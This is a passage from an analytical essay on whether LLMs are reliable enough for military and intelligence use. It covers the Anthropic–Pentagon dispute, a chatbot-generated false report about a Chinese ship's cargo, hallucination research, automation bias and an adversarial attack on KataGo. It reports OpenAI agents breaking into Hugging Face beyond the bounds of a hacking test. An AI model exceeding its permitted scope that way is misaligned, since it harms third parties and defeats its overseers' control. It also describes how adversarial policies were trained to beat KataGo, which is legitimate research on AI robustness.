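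Capability can also grow without reliability. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. They had the skill to attack a real company but couldn't be relied on to stay within the test. Amodei cited the attack as his other reason for alarm, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He warned that a more capable system that behaved the same way could do far more damage, possibly within six to twelve months. So in his view fast progress makes unreliability more urgent. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment.

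Unreliability also doesn't necessarily slow down AI research. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This shows that a model that makes mistakes can do a great deal of useful work where people can test the results, though it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. An error rate that is too high for use in a weapon may therefore matter much less for building the next model.

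Amodei's argument still partly supports the skeptics. If reliability were improving as quickly as capability, he would have less reason to ask for a slowdown. A strategic agent needs both, so its arrival depends on the slower of the two. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also treats the danger as dependent on people's choices, such as how carefully a company trains its models and whether it will hold one back. By then Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If other companies did the same, strategic agents would arrive later for reasons unrelated to what the technology can do.

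### What the Pentagon wanted

In Anthropic's lawsuit, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the disagreement in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic said that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department said that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

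In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", according to the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two exceptions. In January, Hegseth's memorandum made "any lawful use" a required term in the department's AI contracts.

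SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a podcast in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave his side. He asked listeners to imagine that the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator might not be able to make out the target by eye, he said, while an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space, against an incoming missile. He also described a laser that shoots down drones by itself while the soldiers on a base sleep, and asked who could oppose that.

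The examples are good because they change the standard a machine has to meet. With 90 seconds to act, a person may do no better than a machine that errs fairly often, and a false alarm in space would probably waste an interceptor and kill nobody. A drone looking for enemy soldiers in a crowded street could kill civilians by mistake. Amodei's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" covers both, although one system could be good enough for the first job and far too dangerous for the second. By Michael's own account, Anthropic saw the difference, since it offered him separate exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm.

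It is less clear that either job needs an LLM. Since about 1980, Navy ships have carried guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles using radar and conventional software. Cummings's proposed ban on generative AI would not apply to them.

Michael responded to the offer by saying that exceptions don't work, because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He has a point, because Amodei objected to the reliability of current models, and a contract could outlast several generations of them. Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. That would be absurd with a missile 90 seconds away. Anthropic disputes parts of his account of the talks, and Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control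 over operations beyond its usage policy.

On the day of Amodei's statement, the department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. Michael's laser is consistent with that statement only if switching it on before going to bed counts as human involvement. The military later said that humans made the final decisions when it used AI tools in the war with Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

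Still, neither man claimed that Claude could now run a weapon by itself. Michael said on the podcast that he needed a steady partner on autonomy because "someday it'll be real", and that early versions were starting to appear. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". The two sides seem to have disagreed more about who should decide when Claude was ready than about what it could do.

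On that question the department had a strong claim, because it answers to elected leaders and Anthropic does not. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the phrase "all lawful uses" does not address his complaint about reliability, because a use can be lawful even if the system is too unreliable for it.

### The argument for learning by use

Hegseth's memorandum ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect systems. One reason to agree with him is that a system has to be used to become dependable. People find out how a machine fails by using it, as Parnas and Cummings both accept.

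The history of the American Mark 14 torpedo supports part of this argument. The Navy had barely tested it with live warheads before the Second World War. In combat it ran too deep, and its detonators often went off early or not at all. Submarine crews complained, but the Navy took nearly two years to fix all the faults. Officers confirmed the faults with simple experiments, such as firing torpedoes through a net in Australia and dropping them onto steel plates in Hawaii. They could have done the same experiments in peacetime, when a failed torpedo would not have let an enemy ship escape.

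LLMs are harder to improve through use. Judge Lin found that a Claude model on the Pentagon's systems does not change as people use it. Anthropic cannot see what users ask it and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The company does respond to feedback from the department, but users can report only the mistakes they notice. Someone who asks for a memo about his own unit will probably spot an invented fact. An analyst who asks for a summary of 500 intercepted messages may not, and then nobody learns from the error. The argument for learning by use is therefore strongest for low-stakes, familiar jobs whose errors are easy to see, which are very different from command.

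Delay can also kill people. If a drone hits a barracks that an automatic laser would have protected, the soldiers inside die because of caution. Nobody is likely to count them as casualties of a decision about AI, because their deaths result from something people did not do. Anyone deciding whether to wait would have to weigh these deaths against those an unready weapon might cause, and neither Michael nor Amodei estimated either number.

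Anthropic's refusal may not have caused much delay. Google, OpenAI and xAI all accepted the Pentagon's terms, Michael said, though some still had to prepare their systems for classified work. Hegseth told Anthropic that its rivals had never raised such concerns. But agreeing to let the department decide, without raising concerns, doesn't show that a rival's model works or that it could aim a weapon better than Claude.

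Michael justified the push for autonomy partly by competition with China, whose military writers have doubts of their own. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts who worried about military data, communications networks, testing, and whether AI was trustworthy enough to use. They were describing obstacles for China's armed forces to overcome, and some, such as poor data or weak networks, would remain even if the models improved. Their doubts concern how soon China could use AI in war, not how fast AI will progress, and they are about older systems than today's.

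If Chinese officers distrust their own AI, China may field it more slowly than the Pentagon fears, which slightly weakens the case for haste. Some of that case remains, because a Chinese officer who reads Hegseth's memorandum could conclude that China must hurry too.

### The blacklisting and the courts

At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential.

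Anthropic did not give in. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the designation. One of the laws he relied on defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. According to Amodei, the Pentagon had never used the label against an American company.

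Michael wrote the memorandum that justified it, and parts of it resemble a skeptic's case against military AI. He warned that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Claude could degrade or "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating a "black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors. Judge Lin rejected some of these claims, finding that Anthropic had no means of altering or shutting down a model once the department had it, and that the department tests each new model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so Michael's remaining technical worries applied equally to the rival models that the Pentagon was adopting.

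His main grievance was with Anthropic. He wrote that the risk rose when the company insisted on its terms, and rose again when it aired the dispute in the press. A weapon that depends on a supplier who may withdraw cooperation is unreliable in a sense, but better engineering would not fix that. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, emphasized the same problem in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), citing the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

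Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled one designation unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

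On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not think it mattered whether Anthropic's motives were good. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

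That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but it does not bar other federal agencies from using it. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials had already planned to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive. Michael maintained on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker,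 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

Neither court ruled on whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon. The appeals judges discussed its unpredictability but seemed to count it in the Pentagon's favour. Judge Gregory Katsas said at the hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In November a Trump-aligned think tank opposed the rehearing and pointed to Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI, according to Foretek (2026), *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. If a company's admissions help the government to blacklist it, other companies may say less about what their models do badly, and the Pentagon could then know less about what it is buying.

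### Whether anyone can check a "not yet"

Amodei may well be right that Claude is not ready for autonomous weapons, but outsiders could not check, because he did not say how often it would attack the wrong target, what rate he would accept, or what test might change his mind. Without such a standard, a restriction based on one model can carry over to the next without anyone reassessing it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that government agencies soon wanted to use for cybersecurity. In May the company still maintained both exceptions. Mythos may have been no more fit to run a weapon than earlier models, but nobody outside the company could tell whether Anthropic had tested it for that.

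A testable version of the claim might be that Claude, shown video from a drone at a given height and in given weather, mistakes civilians for soldiers more often than trained crews do. Critics could run that test, and Anthropic could repeat it on each new model. This would also address Michael's complaint about the next 20 years, because the contract could lift the restriction for a particular use once a model passed. The Army War College's experiments with staff officers were more useful because they at least identified tasks that LLMs failed. The Pentagon's argument also lacks a testable standard. Its weapons-testing rules may set one, but it did not publicly offer one to Anthropic, and "all lawful uses" does not specify a failure rate.

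For now, outsiders have to decide how far to trust a company's judgement of its own product. Anthropic is well informed about its models, and Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from knowing how they behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". A seller is also usually more believable when it says its product can't do a job than when it says it can, and Anthropic had money to lose. It had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million and risked losing other customers who did defence work.

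But Anthropic also had reasons to refuse that were unrelated to error rates. It presents itself as the careful AI company, and a massacre of civilians by Claude would ruin that reputation. It also told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". If those values are the obstacle to autonomous weapons, better test results will not remove it. Amodei's remark that such weapons may prove critical suggests that he would eventually accept them, but until Anthropic commits to a test for accepting them, a skeptical general can reasonably suspect that its refusal is permanent.

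His claim about the speed of progress calls for the opposite caution, because a company that sells AI gains when people believe AI is improving fast. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published the September essay, and it began trading in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. But readers can check this claim for themselves, because outside researchers test each new model and publish the scores. There is no comparable public record of how often Claude would choose the wrong target.

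## Whether fabricated answers can be reduced or predicted

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and the analyst who wrote it had relied on a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The chatbot's mistake put armed personnel and aircraft in motion even though it controlled no weapon and gave no orders.

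### The Chinese ship

Ynetnews's summary of the CNN report lets a reader follow the error from start to finish.

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied information about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. An analyst at a special operations command put it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo.
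3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

The model made its error in the second step, and people failed to check it in every step after that. The analyst either did not compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest or did not notice the difference. The formatting step then made the error harder to see, because an officer may question a claim in a chat window but is used to acting on one in an official report. The people planning the operation trusted the document until almost the last moment.

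The final check caught the error. If it was a routine step before any boarding, the military's procedures worked, though late. If someone just happened to get suspicious, the procedures failed and the ship's crew were lucky. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the planners, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

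The story rests on four unnamed sources, and not all of them confirmed every detail. CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), attributes the boarding party to two sources. One of those two and a third person said that planes were in the air. Only one source said the report "almost started a war", and Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that there is too little public evidence to tell whether a clash would have followed. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not reply to CNN.

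CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told the network that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

CNN also could not establish what the cargo was, which matters more. If the manifest listed machine tools and the chatbot invented a shipment of centrifuge parts, that was a hallucination. But if the cargo had both civilian and nuclear uses, as vacuum pumps and high-strength steel do, a human analyst might also have misjudged it. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, when the tubes were for artillery rockets. Experts at the Department of Energy had checked the claim and said the tubes were a poor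 fit for centrifuges, but the agencies overrode them.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have called for the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate the incident. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material they released did not independently establish that the failure happened. No watchdog seems to have published a finding since, and in October NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026) still relied on CNN's account.

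The senators' letter also mentions an American strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly used outdated geographical data. The missile hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people. The evidence suggests that hallucination was not the cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed humans. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an investigation that found the main failures were that the military missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its systems did not share information. A model that never fabricated anything could still have selected the school as a target if nobody gave it the note.

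### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, trace fabrication to two stages of a model's training.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text and becomes very good at anything with a pattern, such as spelling. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not seen the date often enough can only produce a plausible one. The paper proves a rough lower limit on such errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least a fifth of the birthday questions wrong. The cargo of one ship on one voyage is even harder to get right, because it probably appears nowhere in the training text.

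Models answer even when they don't know, the paper argues, because of the tests that developers use to train and compare them in the later stage. Most of these tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would therefore average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice, as it does for a student in a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for mistakes.

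The authors' remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. The examiner picks a level of confidence, *t*, below which the model should decline to answer, and sets the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model does better by answering when it is confident enough and declining when it is not. The following table shows how a model that is 80% sure of its answer would score. Declining scores zero.

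| Confidence required (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1 |
| 99% | 99 | −19 |

One proposal is to state the threshold in the question, so that the same model can follow different standards. Someone looking for ideas for a training exercise might accept 50%, while someone deciding whether to board a Chinese ship would want well over 90%.

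In 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its small models that shows how much declining to answer can reduce errors. Both were tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that its makers chose partly because GPT-4 got them wrong. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The newer model made about a third as many errors, but it would have ranked lower on a test that counts only correct answers.

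The remedy depends on the model's confidence being accurate. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood will state it under any of the penalties in the table except the last. The remedy also needs questions with known answers, because the examiner has to know when to deduct points. Developers can collect thousands of such questions about birthdays or cargo codes, but they can't easily do so for whether an enemy will negotiate after losing a city, which is closer to what a strategic agent would have to judge.

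### What the impossibility proofs assume

Cummings calls fabrication inherent to generative AI, and some mathematicians have published proofs that seem to support her. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a method that logicians have long used to show that no list can be complete. They put all the models that anyone could build in a numbered list. They then define the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

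The proof is sound, but it assumes that the model must answer every question and that the truth can be anything a computer could calculate, including a set of answers constructed to defeat the models. It also does not establish how often a model errs on the questions people ask. The theorem would hold equally for a model that erred once in a trillion answers and one that erred in half of them. Suzuki and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem and prove that, with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can still become negligible.

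An earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala (2024), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, is closer to real systems. It shows that a model whose probabilities match its training data must invent some facts like birthdays. But developers don't have to leave a model in that state, and they can teach it to decline to answer. The 2025 paper by Kalai and his colleagues gives a simple counterexample, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that says "I don't know" to everything else. It never fabricates, but it can answer too few questions to be much use to a military staff.

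The skeptics are right if "inherent" means that engineers cannot get the error rate to exactly zero in a system that tries to answer everything, but how high the rate stays has to be measured.

### How often models fabricate

The figures skeptics quote can mislead unless the model, date and test are given. One range, 27% to 85%, comes from HalluLens, a benchmark that Bang and colleagues (2025) built largely at Meta. They asked models from 2024 short questions about facts in Wikipedia and did not let them look anything up. GPT-4o was wrong in about 45% of the answers it gave. The model with the lowest rate, a large Llama model, declined to answer more than half of the questions.

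The other range, 33% to 79%, comes from the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. The 33% is for o3 on questions about public figures, and the 79% is for o4-mini on SimpleQA, again without web search. Both models fabricated more on those tests than their 2024 predecessor, o1, which had rates of 16% and 44%, so newer models do not always fabricate less.

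More recent results show the same unevenness. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, runs AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. It defines the hallucination rate unusually, as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

| Model | Date of result | Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience |
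|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 86% |

Google cut its rate by almost half in three months. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded, 57%, but it nearly always guessed when it did not know the answer. Its 86% rate applies only to the 43% of questions it did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions, which is still a lot for anyone who has to act on them. All three companies' tests are deliberately hard, and developers have since released newer models, whose rates may be quite different.

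Error rates in ordinary use are lower. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tested models on questions typical of those people ask ChatGPT, let them search the web, and had another LLM check the answers for mistakes. The grader found at least one major factual error in 4.8% of the answers from GPT-5's reasoning version and in 22% of those from o3, which was released four months earlier. OpenAI ran the test itself, and an LLM grader can miss errors, but the drop is large.

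A strategist's questions would probably fall between the two kinds. Many would be routine, like most of what people ask ChatGPT, but the most important would often concern obscure, recent or secret facts, making them more like the questions in the hard tests. No public benchmark measures how often current models misread a cargo manifest.

### Giving the model documents

When the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, it promised that retrieving documents and checking Google Search would make outputs reliable. In this technique, which engineers call grounding, the system first finds relevant documents, and the model then answers from them instead of from memory. It is the obvious way to handle questions about facts that were never in the training text.

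Having a model answer from a database of real documents reduces fabricated answers but does not eliminate them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial legal research tools that answer from databases of real cases. Two of the tools hallucinated in more than 17% of their answers and a third in about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without the databases. During the tests, in 2024, at least one of the vendors was advertising citations free of hallucinations. Some errors were hard to spot because the cited case was real but did not support the claim.

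A model can make things up even when it is given the right document. Vectara, a company that sells AI systems that answer from supplied documents, tests models by asking them to summarise a text using only what it contains. In November 2025 it introduced a harder version with longer documents, on which Gemini 3 Pro added something unsupported in 13.6% of its summaries and several other leading models exceeded 10%. Vectara suggested that models trained to reason at length may be more inclined to add their own inferences, which can help solve a puzzle but make a summary less faithful to its source.

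According to CNN, the chatbot in the ship case also drew on documents, including public sources and signals intelligence, and still reached the wrong conclusion. Combining sources creates new ways to fail. A system could match a manifest to an intercepted call about another ship with a similar name. Every document it cited would be real, so an officer who checked only that the sources existed would find nothing wrong.

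### Predicting which answers are false

Cummings would accept errors that engineers could predict, and researchers have made some progress towards predicting them. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal (2024) describe one method in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. They put the same question to a model several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If a chatbot says that a crate contains pump housings, then centrifuge parts, then dental equipment, it is probably making things up. The method counts "pump housings" and "casings for pumps" as agreement because they mean the same thing.

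They tested how well this score separates right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the score rated the wrong one as less certain about 79% of the time, averaged over models and sets of questions. The figure was 69% for a simpler method that ignored meaning, and guessing would get 50%. The score is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but in about one pair in five the wrong answer would look more certain. The models in the main tests are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

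The method also misses consistent errors, as the paper acknowledges, because it only catches answers that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model has learned something false, or misreads a product code the same way each time, it will give the same wrong answer every time and receive an excellent score. The analyst's chatbot could have made either kind of error. Asking it again would have exposed an answer that varied, but would have made a consistent error more convincing.

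### When the cargo is rare

Even a very accurate system will produce mostly false alarms if it searches for something rare. Suppose a navy uses an AI system to screen 10,000 ship manifests, and 10 of the ships carry illicit nuclear components. The system flags 90% of the illicit cargoes and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. These numbers are invented and assume a favorable case for the system.

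The system would flag 9 of the 10 guilty ships and 1% of the 9,990 innocent ones, or about 100. Only about 8% of the 109 ships on its list would be guilty, so a commander who heard that the system was "99% accurate on innocent ships" and boarded one from the list would probably be boarding an innocent ship.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than improving detection. If the system caught all 10 guilty ships, the list would still contain 100 innocent ones. If false alarms fell to 0.1%, the list would have about 9 guilty ships and 10 innocent ones. At 0.01%, a hundredfold improvement, roughly nine in ten flagged ships would be guilty, and the list would be close to evidence rather than just a reason to look further.

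The share of guilty ships among those screened matters just as much. If the navy screened only vessels that had recently called at a port known for smuggling, and one in ten of those was guilty, about 91% of the original system's flags would be correct. The analyst may have had good reasons for looking at the Chinese ship, but nobody has said what they were. Officers who receive a finished report usually don't know how many other ships the system looked at or how often it raises an alarm, so they can't tell whether a flag has an 8% or a 91% chance of being correct.

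A list with many false alarms can still be valuable. Missing a shipment of nuclear components could be a disaster, and telephoning the shipping agent or comparing the manifest with port records takes little effort. Simple checks like these are the sensible response to a weak flag, whereas sending an armed boarding party is a much more serious step, especially when the ship belongs to a nuclear power.

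### Whether people catch the errors

A second opinion could remove most of the false flags from such a list. Suppose a human reviewer correctly dismisses 90% of the false flags and confirms 90% of the true ones. Of the 109 flagged ships, about 8 guilty and 10 innocent ones would remain, so the chance that a flagged ship is guilty would rise from one in twelve to nearly even. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the machine's. If the reviewer tends to accept the machine's output, the second opinion adds little.

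Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, thinks that human review is often weak protection. When a model draws on thousands of data points, she says, a person could not sift through them all to check the output. This is convincing for broad conclusions, such as an assessment of public mood in a foreign city, where the reviewer would have to redo the whole analysis, but less convincing for a single claim about what a ship is carrying. Officials found the mistake in the report on the Chinese ship once they examined it, before anyone boarded, but nobody had looked for it earlier.

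Experiments suggest that people often don't check a chatbot's answers. Defense One (2026) cites research by Shaw and Nave at the Wharton School on what they call "cognitive surrender". They gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot to consult, and secretly made the chatbot give some wrong answers. Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants did about 25 percentage points better when it was right and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Paying them for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced the harm from wrong answers but did not eliminate it. Defense One says that users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, but the experiments showed only that they followed wrong answers. Most may not have noticed the errors.

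Chatbots' tendency to agree with their users may make this worse. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites a Princeton study of this tendency, in which people tried to work out the rule behind a series of numbers. Talking to an ordinary chatbot left them more confident but "no closer to the truth". An analyst who already suspects a ship and asks a chatbot whether its cargo could be for a weapons programme may get similar encouragement.

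The participants in these studies were not intelligence professionals, and they worked on puzzles rather than manifests. Evidence from medicine is more relevant because the people involved were doing their own jobs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and about 45% among the most experienced.

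Those results fit what veteran intelligence officials told CNN. One source said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The officials said that younger analysts who are used to AI tools may be more willing to trust them, and that the tools increase the pressure to produce reports quickly.

A more reliable model could make its remaining errors harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for a target, as airport staff do with luggage X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone who finds a mistake in every second report from a chatbot will read the next one carefully, but if the chatbot errs only once in a hundred reports, he may well stop looking. The improvement would still be worth having, because at the experiment's miss rates about 0.3 errors per hundred reports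 would get past him, instead of 3.5. But a commander should not assume that reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors as the machine gets better.

Checking would be more likely to work if the Pentagon required reports to mark which claims came from a model and to attach the passage in the manifest that supports each one. The Pentagon could also have a second analyst identify the cargo from the original documents before seeing the chatbot's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the advice, although they liked those versions least.

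Different parts of the military use different tools under different instructions, and officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before an operation. The Government Accountability Office found similar uncertainty about systems still in development. Of the ten officials it surveyed, each working on a military AI project, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so they may still get continuous monitoring.

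These checks take time, and the Pentagon is adopting AI largely to save time. For a memo or a supply schedule, a full check might not be worth the time. It is easier to justify before boarding a ship in transit, because the ship will usually still be within reach after an analyst has spent an hour on its manifest.

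## Whether a system that an enemy can fool can be trusted in war

The chatbot misread the Chinese ship's cargo without any enemy interference. An enemy could search for inputs that reliably cause such mistakes and save those inputs for when they would do the most damage.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose an army uses AI to spot tanks in drone footage. Testers show the system 10,000 pictures of vehicles, and it labels 99% of them correctly. The enemy then discovers a paint pattern that makes the system label a tank as a lorry every time. No test picture contained the pattern, so the test could not have revealed this weakness.

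The enemy paints all 200 of its tanks and sends them down a road that 9,800 civilian vehicles also use that week. The system misses every tank but still gets 99% of the civilian vehicles right, so its accuracy on all the traffic is 97%, which looks like a slight decline.

In civilian life a rare fault usually stays rare, because nobody is trying to cause it. If a certain kind of shadow confuses a car's camera, the car will encounter that shadow only now and then. An enemy who finds a similar fault in a weapon will trigger it as often as possible. A commander therefore needs to know how well the system performs on the worst inputs an enemy can produce, and how hard those inputs are to find.

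Some civilian systems have opponents too. Fraudsters probe a bank's software and repeat whatever gets through, and banks use the software anyway. But a bank can refund the customer and change the software the next day, while an army may not be able to recover from being fooled once.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman program

The best evidence on this problem comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

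KataGo became strong by playing against itself. The researchers instead trained their attacker against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat this one opponent rather than to play well. The researchers could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but they did not use the network's internal settings.

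The first attacker tricked the Go program KataGo into ending the game too early. It was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The trick relied on a technicality in the scoring rules, and after a simple fix the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the process against the repaired program, and the second attacker found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, enough by the researchers' estimate to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Longer searches helped only somewhat. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of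 50 games.

This attacker was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Teaching a system to decline when it is unsure, as Kalai and his colleagues propose for LLMs, would therefore not have helped here.

People could use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

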